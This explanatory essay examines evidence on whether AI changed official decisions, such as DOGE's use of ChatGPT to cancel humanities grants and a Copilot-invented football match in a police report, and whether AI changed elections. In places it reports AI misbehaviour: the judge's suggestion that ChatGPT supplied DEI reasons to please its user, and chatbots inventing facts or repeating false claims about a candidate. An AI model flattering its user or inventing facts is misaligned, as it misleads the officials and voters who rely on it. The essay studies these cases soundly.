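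Three scholarly societies, the Authors Guild and seven grant holders sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the record of the decision, all from the NEH and none mentioning AI. In December 2025 the judge ruled that this record was incomplete and let the plaintiffs demand more. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. According to a list of exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), lawyers questioned four officials under oath in late January 2026.

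In May 2026, Judge McMahon ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that the people who decided on them, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had no legal power over the grants. Both men were in their twenties and worked for DOGE, the cost-cutting "Department of Government Efficiency" that President Trump set up in January 2025. Neither had worked in government or the humanities before.

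### From the prompt to the spreadsheet

The president had ordered agencies to stop funding work on "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". Before DOGE arrived, NEH staff had rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection to these subjects. On 13 March 2025 they sent the ratings to Fox and Cavanaugh.

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among the 1,162 that staff had rated "N/A". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Nobody had told him to use a chatbot, according to Techdirt's *Turns Out The DOGE Bros Who Killed Humanities Grants Are Kinda Sensitive*.

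The question was so broad that ChatGPT answered yes for a scholarly edition of Roman laws, a whaling museum and recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979. It also answered yes for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a project in which veterans in West Texas would read war literature. The descriptions of the two veterans' projects differed in other ways too, but ChatGPT explained its yes by citing the contributions of Chinese American veterans, and its no by saying only that the project focused on veterans.

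Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings into one spreadsheet of 1,057 "DEI" grants. According to American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), the list also included every grant that NEH staff had flagged, so 1,057 is not ChatGPT's own count. The two sources can be told apart by the "DEI Rationale" column, which has a note for some grants that the NEH had identified DEI involvement and ChatGPT's explanation, word for word, for the rest.

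That column is direct proof that Fox used ChatGPT's output. It is much stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the lawyers had both the original output and the spreadsheet he pasted it into. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". But McMahon noted that neither Fox nor the government could name one grant where Fox had read ChatGPT's explanation, disagreed with it and let the grant continue.

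The letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, but DOGE had typed it there. McDonald testified that he did not know anyone had used ChatGPT, and when lawyers showed him some of the explanations, he agreed they made no sense. An investigator who interviewed only McDonald would have received a sincere but misleading answer.

### Would DOGE have cancelled the grants anyway?

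Four totals in the court papers allow a rough comparison of ChatGPT's answers with what happened to the grants. Fox put 1,162 grants to ChatGPT, the combined DEI list had 1,057, DOGE cancelled 1,477, and about 40 survived. If every grant that Fox put to ChatGPT either was cancelled or survived, the groups were approximately as follows.

| NEH staff's rating | ChatGPT's answer | Grants | Cancelled |
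|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Not asked | 350 | All |
| N/A | Yes | 700 | All |
| N/A | No | 460 | 420 |

The plaintiffs put the last group at about 400, so these figures could be out by several dozen.

ChatGPT had no part in the decisions on the first group of grants. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), McDonald told Fox that the NEH had been preparing to cancel those grants itself. In the last group, DOGE accepted all of ChatGPT's "yes" answers and also cancelled about nine in ten of the grants for which ChatGPT had answered "no".

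The remaining 700 are harder to judge. If DOGE would have cancelled them at the same rate as the "no" group without ChatGPT's label, then it would have cancelled about 91% of them anyway, and the label changed the outcome for about 9%, or some 60 grants.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction, because nobody assigned the labels at random. It may be too high, since Fox would have objected to many of the 700 without help. Before he met the NEH's leaders, he had searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". Under oath, he defended ChatGPT's "yes" label for a film about the Colfax Massacre, an 1873 attack on Black Americans, because the film was "focused on a singular race". He gave that explanation afterward, while defending his work, but it fits the search terms he had chosen beforehand.

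The estimate may also be too low. Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could go on the list of grants to keep, so a yes from ChatGPT meant a grant could not be kept. That probably made little difference for the film, but it could have for the Boston Pops recordings, which Fox's search terms would probably have missed. Most of the surviving grants were for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. And without hundreds of ready-made reasons, two men working for three weeks might have left more of the "N/A" grants alone.

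Other evidence suggests that the cancellations did not depend on ChatGPT. On 12 March, the day before Fox received the staff ratings, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants" that listed 1,295 awards. About $322 million of the money was unspent, and Cavanaugh wrote that it "can presumably be clawed back". McDonald testified that the aim was a "clean slate". In an email reported by TribLive, he told Fox that many of the projects were harmless in terms of DEI, but acknowledged that DOGE also wanted to cut them to reduce the deficit. He asked DOGE to spare any grant whose "DEI Rationale" made clear that it had no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

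So DOGE would probably have cancelled most of these grants even without ChatGPT. But if DOGE had not been involved and the NEH had followed its own staff's ratings, it would have had no DEI-related reason to cancel any of the 1,162.

A list of the grants Fox wanted to cancel, dated before he opened ChatGPT, would have nearly settled whether ChatGPT substantially shaped each decision. His keyword spreadsheet is a partial version of this list, although he says he discarded it and did not use it to choose grants. Some of the DOGE team's messages on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically, no longer exist. McMahon declined to penalise the government for their loss because the plaintiffs had won without them and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of court.

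### Putting the responsibility on ChatGPT

The government argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because DOGE chose the tool, wrote the question and adopted the answers, which made ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and its classifications the government's own. She added that lawyers punished by courts for citing cases an AI had invented could have offered the same excuse.

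On this reasoning, a court does not need to know how much the AI changed, only that officials adopted its answers. The judge also found it unlawful to cancel the grants that nobody had labelled as DEI, because DOGE had targeted them for their association with President Biden. The plaintiffs therefore won without having to prove that ChatGPT changed the outcome for any grant. They had obtained a temporary order blocking the cancellations in 2025, before anyone outside the government could show how DOGE had used ChatGPT.

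McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated questions that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to please him. ChatGPT answered no for roughly 40% of the grants, which counts somewhat against this conjecture, and the words "relate at all" could by themselves explain many of the strange answers. Researchers could test the idea by giving the same model the same 1,162 descriptions with a neutral question and a definition of DEI.

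The ruling comes from a trial court. The government's main objections were legal, including an argument that a different court should hear disputes over grants. A reversal on such a ground would not affect the evidence about ChatGPT, since the government admitted the prompt and the resulting spreadsheet entries.

### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. It relied on advice from West Midlands Police, whose intelligence report mentioned a match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a web search. In January 2026, he wrote to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee to correct this, saying that the mistake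 had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

The invented match was a tracer, like the misread date in the earlier example of a refusal letter. People seldom invent a whole match, so its presence in the report suggested that an AI was involved, even while the force denied using one. Guildford then confirmed in a letter that it had. Together, the match and the letter establish involvement and uptake.

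The evidence does not establish that Copilot caused the ban. The West Ham match was one item in a longer case against admitting the Maccabi supporters. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the force's work and found confirmation bias, with officers looking for material that supported a ban. He found other inaccuracies, including exaggerated claims about disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam. If the force already wanted a ban, an officer would probably have recommended it even without the West Ham match.

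An officer used Copilot, but the advisory group made the decision, so an investigator would need to trace Copilot's influence first on the police report and then on the group. A time-stamped Copilot history and earlier drafts of the report would show whether the police had settled on a ban before the search. Detailed minutes would show whether anyone in the group had relied on the false match.

### A minister's chat history

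Sometimes the AI's answers survive but can't be connected to any known decision. In March 2025, *New Scientist* published ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, which it had obtained from his department under freedom-of-information law. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant. The department said that he did not use ChatGPT as a substitute for advice from officials.

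These records prove only that ChatGPT was involved in his work. To show that he used its answers, someone would have to find its reasons for slow adoption in a later speech or policy paper, then check that his officials' briefings didn't already include them. A podcast appearance would be simpler to check, but a press officer could easily have suggested the same well-known science programmes. His diary and the briefings he received before each chat would help. Without them, the department's reply is as hard to verify as any other self-report.

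Kyle had already spoken publicly about using ChatGPT, which gave journalists a reason to make the request. A minister who used it more heavily but never mentioned it would be less likely to receive one.

### Claims refused in 1.2 seconds

An investigator may have evidence about the human reviewer but little about the software. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, ProPublica (2023) examined software that the American health insurer Cigna used to flag claims where the treatment did not match the insurer's list of acceptable diagnoses. Company doctors then signed the refusals. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

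Doctors spent an average of just over a second per claim, or about 100 hours for all 300,000. Former employees described signing refusals in batches, so many claims probably got no individual attention. This is strong evidence that the software's flag settled the outcome in practice, much stronger than a low override rate would be.

Even so, timing data cannot show how many patients would have been paid after a proper review. A claim for a test that the policy plainly excludes would fail however long the doctor spent on it. Cigna could have estimated the number by giving the full records for a random sample of refused claims to doctors who did not know about the flags. If those doctors approved 30% of the sample, about 90,000 claimants would have gone unpaid because of the flag and the missing review together.

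Cigna says the system is simple sorting software, not AI. That affects whether the case belongs in a count of AI incidents, but it hardly changes how to investigate it, because anyone investigating a language model in the same role would want the same timing records and blind review.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The deadliest case also has the weakest public evidence. In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

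Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

These statements do not necessarily conflict. Software can work as designed but use an outdated record that lists a school as a military site, and a person can approve the result without checking it. That would be over-reliance on AI without a software fault. But an analyst working by hand from the same record might have chosen the same building, in which case the outdated intelligence would explain the strike with or without the AI.

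The pace of the campaign does not settle this either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked in parallel and prepared some targets long before. The file on this target would be more useful evidence. It should show when someone last updated the entry for the building, whether Maven proposed or ranked it, what Claude received and returned, who saw the warnings, and how long the reviewer spent before approving the strike. Until the Pentagon publishes such records, even the claim that AI was involved in this strike rests on reports that outsiders cannot check.

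### What the evidence proved

| Case | Involvement | Uptake | Counterfactual influence | Most useful missing record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities grants | Proved | Proved, by copied text | Probably small for most grants | DOGE's own choices before it used ChatGPT |
| Maccabi supporters | Proved | Proved, by the invented match | Not shown, and probably small | Drafts from before the Copilot search |
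| Minister's chats | Proved | Not shown | Not shown | Briefings and diary from before each chat |
| Insurance refusals | Proved for software that Cigna says is not AI | Strongly suggested by the timing | Not measured | A blind review of refused claims |
| Minab | Reported, not documented for this strike | Not shown | Not shown | The file on the target |

None of these investigations proved that an AI changed the outcome. In four of the five cases, the most useful missing record is one made before the AI's output, or a fresh judgment made without it. Chat histories are easier to request, but they would have strengthened only the evidence in the first two columns.

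### Careful users leave fewer traces

Among official decisions that involved AI, the known cases overrepresent careless officials. Fox pasted ChatGPT's sentences unedited into a government spreadsheet, and the police left in a false match that anyone could have looked up. A more careful official could have rewritten the sentences and deleted the match, and still followed the AI's advice on the decision.

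Suppose AI changes 1,000 official decisions in a year. Careless users, who copy and paste its output, make 100 of them, and each decision has a 20% chance of becoming public. Careful users make the other 900, each with a 0.5% chance. The public would hear of about 20 careless cases and four or five careful ones. More than 80% of the known cases would involve careless use, although careless users made only 10% of the decisions. Someone who read only about the known cases would wrongly conclude that AI mostly influences careless officials.

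Whether AI's role is exposed also depends on who is harmed and whether they have the means to challenge the decision. The grant holders had national associations, lawyers and a court willing to order the release of documents. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal against refusals from its system. If an AI summary left out a benefits claimant's hospital letter, the claimant would have no invented match to point to and probably no lawyer.

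Errors such as invented football matches will probably become less useful for detecting AI use. Newer models should make fewer of them, so official reports will contain fewer obvious signs of AI output, even if officials use the models more. Investigators will then depend more on records that agencies decide in advance to keep.

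## Whether AI changed an election

The lawyers in the humanities grants case could compare a government spreadsheet with ChatGPT's answers, but an investigator can't compare a voter's ballot with what a chatbot told her. Voting is secret, so no record connects a voter to her choice, and usually only she and the company that runs the chatbot can see what it said. An investigator would have to ask her how she voted and what the chatbot told her, and people are poor judges of what influenced them.

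Proof that AI persuaded many voters would not show that it changed the result. If chatbots had led 25,000 people to switch from one candidate to another and 25,000 to switch the other way, they would have changed 50,000 decisions but left the totals the same. Persuasion experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide which side the chatbot argues for.

### From one voter to the total

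A rough estimate of AI's effect on a two-candidate race needs four numbers:

$\text{shift} = e \times k \times n \times s$

Here $e$ is the share of voters exposed to the AI, and $k$ is the average size of its effect on their vote choice, in percentage points, regardless of direction. The net direction, $n$, is the share of exposed voters pushed towards candidate A minus the share pushed towards candidate B, and $s$ is the fraction of the effect that lasts until polling day.

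If 20% of voters consult a chatbot just before voting, and it moves them all 2 points towards A, A's share of the total vote rises by 0.4 points. If it pushes half of them each way, $n$ is zero and the total does not shift. With a 60–40 split in A's favour, $n$ is 0.2 and the shift is 0.08 points. About a third of the effect on Lin and colleagues' American participants remained after a month. At that rate, the 0.4 points would shrink to 0.13 if voters consulted the chatbot a month before voting.

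When a voter moves from B to A, B loses a vote and A gains one, so a shift changes the gap between the candidates by up to twice its size. A shift of 0.4 points could therefore overturn a lead of up to 0.8 points, which is 40,000 votes in an election with five million voters. Most leads are larger than that, but some are much smaller. Where seats are decided locally, pushes in opposite directions may also cancel out across the country but not in a particular seat.

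### How many voters a study needs

Suppose researchers randomly give one group of voters a chatbot, give another group nothing, and find out how both groups voted. If the race is close to even and each group has $N$ people, the difference between the groups has a standard error of

$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{N} + \frac{0.25}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{N}}$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need $d$ to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for $N$ gives

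$N \approx \frac{4}{d^2}$

| True difference between the groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 10,000 |
| 1 point | 40,000 |
| 0.4 points | 250,000 |
| 0.2 points | 1,000,000 |

This table includes two versions of the example above. If everyone in the first group talks to the chatbot, the expected difference is 2 points and researchers need 10,000 people per group. If they only offer the chatbot and a fifth of the group uses it, the difference falls to 0.4 points and they need 25 times as many people. Researchers need fewer people if they know how each person voted last time, because they can then account for much of the variation unrelated to AI. If such background information explained three-quarters of the variation, they would need only a quarter as many people.

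### Voters and AI in November 2026

Estimates of the share of voters exposed to AI before the US midterms of 3 November 2026 depend heavily on how pollsters asked. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites estimates that 8% to 40% of American adults have used AI for election information. The table adds figures from Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), which describes a survey by a foundation of political consultants.

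| What people told pollsters | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% | Caucus AI |
| Used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% | Labow |
| Used or planned to use AI to decide who to vote for | 10% | Labow |
| Planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot | 20% | Xinhua |
| Had received election details from an AI search summary | about 40% | Xinhua |

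The 10% who used AI to decide, or planned to, are probably the most relevant. If AI moved all of them 2 points the same way, the total would shift by 0.2 points, and a study would need a million people in each group to detect it. Search summaries reach many more people, but glancing at one involves much less exposure than talking to a chatbot for nine minutes.

People who consult chatbots may also be harder to persuade than the average voter. In the poll reported by Caucus AI, 9% of voters undecided between the parties said they were likely to ask a chatbot about candidates, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% backing Republicans.

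A difference between how AI users and other people voted would be weak evidence that AI changed votes, because the groups also differ in age. Caucus AI found that 21% of voters under 35 were likely to ask a chatbot about candidates, compared with only 8% of those over 65, and young people vote differently from old people for many reasons unrelated to AI. A difference would also be hard to detect. The poll that Labow reports had 2,140 respondents, of whom about 450 (21%) were AI users, so only a gap of about seven points or more could be reliably distinguished from chance.

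Company data can replace some of this guesswork. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* analysed figures that Anthropic released for April and May. Politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, about as much as home furnishing, and 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states with primary elections in May, the political share rose by about 20% compared with 22 states that voted later. So elections lead people to discuss politics with chatbots more, but the data count conversations, and one keen user can have dozens, so they don't show how many voters asked or what those voters did next.

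Britain's AI Security Institute found that about one in eight voters used chatbots for information around the 2024 general election. Some of them would otherwise have used a search engine. In the institute's tests, people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used ordinary search. If chatbots and search also lead voters to similar choices, switching from search to chatbots would change few votes, even if many people switched.

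### Errors and slant

Tests before the midterms found many mistakes in chatbots' answers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. The advocacy group States United found that accuracy had improved, but chatbots often relied on crowdsourced websites instead of authoritative sources and gave incomplete answers. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, although most could not recognise AI-made images.

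An error rate doesn't show which side the errors favor. If the mistakes hurt both parties equally, or concern details that no voter cares about, a 36% error rate could leave the result unchanged. A single false story about one candidate could have a larger effect. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims. This error clearly worked against Talarico, but its effect on votes depends on how many Texans got the false answer, believed it and had not yet voted.

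A chatbot's mistakes about voting rules can stop people from voting at all. If it gives the wrong deadline to supporters of both candidates, the lower turnout may hardly affect who wins.

The Algorithms+Elections Project measured slant more directly. In the last days before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans). With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a very small amount. The slant came from what the answers emphasised rather than from outright recommendations, which the judges found in only two of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

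If Democrats and Republicans use ChatGPT in similar numbers, a slant like this mostly cancels out in the vote total. It could still influence individuals by keeping wavering voters in both parties from switching. A survey that looked for people who changed their minds would miss this effect, because these voters stayed with their party.

Chatbots in the Netherlands showed a slant that doesn't cancel out so neatly, favouring both ends of the political spectrum over the middle. Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection regulator asked chatbots which party suited various voters. According to University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA came out on top in more than 56% of cases, while the centrist party D66 barely appeared. In the election, D66 came first, and both PVV and GroenLinks–PvdA lost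 seats. That result rules out a very large effect but not a modest one, because the two parties might have lost even more seats without the chatbots.

No published study appears to have linked voters' actual chatbot conversations to verified votes. The closest evidence is an experiment with 2,474 Californians and Texans before the 2024 election. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that people who used an AI voter guide, built on information from the nonpartisan site Ballotpedia, said they were more likely to vote. They also chose candidates closer to their own policy views. The experiment measured intentions, and the researchers designed the guide to be neutral, so it is weak evidence of how an ordinary chatbot affects a vote count. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, wrote after the midterms that fundamental questions about the technology's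 reliability and effectiveness remain open.

### Romania's annulled election

The most drastic official response to alleged digital influence was Romania's annulment of its 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent with little support in most polls, won the first round in November with 22.9% of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president released intelligence reports about a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok. The reports described some 25,000 accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, as well as payments to influencers. On 6 December, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off, the court annulled the whole election.

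The court concluded that the campaign had manipulated voters and distorted equality between the candidates. It cited the opaque use of digital technologies and AI, in breach of electoral law, and funding from undeclared sources, when Georgescu had reported spending nothing. The court did not estimate how many votes the campaign had changed or find that Georgescu would have missed the run-off without it. It also didn't separate the effect of AI from that of the coordinated accounts and paid influencers, which featured much more prominently in the public evidence.

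Georgescu won about 2.1 million votes, some 350,000 more than the candidate in third place. For the campaign to have put him in the run-off, it must have brought him at least about one in six of his votes, or about one in nine if those voters would otherwise have split evenly between the next two candidates. An effect that large is possible for someone who rose so quickly, but it is far more than the 0.4 points in the earlier example. But second and third place were only about 2,700 votes apart, so a tiny effect on their supporters could have decided who faced Georgescu.

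Romanian authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun of the election. Another far-right candidate, George Simion, won 41% in the first round but lost the run-off. So many voters wanted such a candidate even without the 2024 TikTok campaign, though anger at the annulment may have increased their number.

The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, responded to the case in January 2025. It advised that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances, where irregularities may have affected the outcome, and should not rely solely on classified intelligence. "May have affected" is a much lower standard than proof that the winner would have been different. A court could hardly require that proof, because it has to decide within days and can't examine anyone's ballot. But this first round was so close that almost any irregularity could meet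 the lower standard.

### The Slovak recording

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a forged audio recording spread online. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, appeared to talk with a journalist about rigging the vote. The media found it harder to rebut because it came out during the legal quiet period before the election. Progressive Slovakia won 18.0% of the vote and lost to Robert Fico's Smer, which won 22.9%. Commentators abroad soon cited the forgery as a possible case of AI swinging an election.

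For the recording to have put Smer ahead, about 2.5% of all voters would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. Nobody knows how many people heard the recording. If a fifth of voters did, and they supported Progressive Slovakia at the same rate as everyone else, only about 4% of all voters were Progressive Slovakia supporters who heard it. Around six in ten of them would have had to switch to their party's main opponent within two days. The required share falls as the audience grows, but even if every voter heard the recording, about one in eight Progressive Slovakia supporters would have had to switch.

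The recording may well have lost Progressive Slovakia some votes, but the evidence that it kept the party from first place is very weak. People who blame the recording sometimes point out that the party did worse than polls had suggested. But exit polls also put the party narrowly ahead, and by then the recording had been circulating for two days. Pollsters had overestimated the party even among people who had just voted, which a late change of mind can't explain.

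Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, looked for similar effects in 2024. They found only 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no sign that these had changed the results. They also found no evidence of a measurable effect on the outcome of the American presidential election, but warned that there was too little data to be sure. These reviews are good evidence against a swing of several points, but they could not have detected a shift of 0.4 points. They also concentrated on fakes and disinformation, whereas many voters in 2026 encountered AI by asking it ordinary questions.

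Campaigns also use far more AI than they did then. Xinhua reports that by October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements with more than $137 million in spending behind them, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Spending measures, at best, how many people were exposed to the advertisements, and without AI the campaigns would have spent the money on ordinary ones.

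### Two ways to predict the effect

Researchers who worry that AI could change an election base their concern on the persuasion experiments. Chen and colleagues warn that someone who gained control of the AI systems people rely on for political advice could quickly run a mass persuasion campaign and, in extreme cases, influence an election. Other researchers doubt this because of the record of past campaigns. Some of the best evidence for their view comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla (one of Chen's two co-authors) and David Broockman. The paper combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising. Its best estimate of the average effect on which candidate Americans chose in a general election was zero.

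The two findings are compatible because the experiments measure the effect of a long conversation with a chatbot that is trying to persuade someone, and few voters ever have one. Lin and colleagues' pro-Harris chatbot raised support for her by 2.1 points. If 20% of voters had that conversation a month before the election and a third of the effect lasted until election day, her support among all voters would rise by 0.14 points. If rival campaigns ran equally good chatbots, most of that gain would disappear.

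Past campaigns have a weak record of changing votes, and whether chatbots do better depends partly on who starts the conversation. A canvasser interrupts people who have mostly made up their minds, while someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate may be unsure and ready to listen. Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where voters can't simply follow their party. A voter who asks a chatbot to compare county council candidates they have never heard of is in a similar position. If AI has already changed an election result, it was more likely in a race like that than in a presidential one, but few researchers are studying county council races.

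Competition may also protect elections less than it used to. Rival advertisements tend to cancel out because different people pay for them, but a single company's model answers millions of voters, so a slant in it would push them all the same way. In the Dutch test, the chatbots showed this kind of slant, putting the same two parties on top in more than half of cases. In the audit of ChatGPT users before the midterms, the slant was very small and leaned towards each user's own party. The sceptics' prediction of little effect on the most prominent races therefore looks better supported for the 2026 midterms, but a change to one widely used model could make it wrong at the next election.

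### Data that could settle it

Chatbot companies have logs of who asked about an election and what the chatbot answered. With users' consent, researchers could join those logs to surveys taken before and after the vote, and to American voter rolls, which record whether people voted but not how they voted. Researchers would then not have to guess who had been exposed, and could measure the slant of the answers people received. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains how ChatGPT handles election questions but gives no figures on how many people ask them.

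Joined records of this kind would be dangerous to hold because they would link named people to their political doubts. A government, employer or hacker who obtained them could use them to intimidate those people. Researchers could reduce the risk by having a third party match the records and release only totals. The totals could still be misleading, because the people who agree to take part may be unusual, and those who ask a chatbot about a candidate may have been about to change their minds anyway.

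Randomly varying the answers would solve that last problem. A company could give some users a detailed comparison of the candidates and others a link to an official guide, then ask both groups how they voted. It could also vary the answers by area and compare official vote counts, which would avoid relying on users' own reports. A Texas governor's re-election campaign set a precedent in 2006 by letting researchers randomise its television advertising across the state. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect had mostly disappeared a week later.

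The obvious objection is that the experiment might itself change the election. The sample-size formula gives a rough idea of the danger. If an effect of size $d$ is real, an experiment just large enough to detect it changes about

$N \times d = \frac{4}{d}$

votes. For an effect of 2 points that is 200 votes, and for a fifth of a point it is 2,000. Smaller effects therefore need experiments that disturb more votes. Two hundred votes spread over a large state would almost never matter, but in a county council race they could decide the winner, and those are the races where AI may have most influence. Researchers could assign equal numbers of people to answers that lean each way, though deliberately slanting anyone's election information is hard to defend.

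Consent is also a problem, because voters who know that a company is varying its answers may read them more suspiciously, but experiments without consent have caused outrage. In 2014, researchers from Stanford and Dartmouth sent about 100,000 Montana voters a leaflet that placed judicial candidates on a political scale and carried the state seal. Both universities apologised. In the 2010 midterms, Facebook showed different election-day messages to 61 million users without asking them, and estimated that this produced about 340,000 extra votes. Nobody could have detected that effect from the election results.

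A less objectionable design would use the changes companies already make to their election answers. In autumn 2026 OpenAI added voting locations and deadlines from the nonprofit Democracy Works to ChatGPT across the United States. If it had introduced the feature a few weeks earlier in some randomly chosen counties, every voter would still have had it by election day. Researchers could have used public records to compare registrations in the two sets of counties before the deadlines passed, without reading any conversations. Measuring the effect on people's choice of candidate would still have required asking them how they voted or comparing vote counts.
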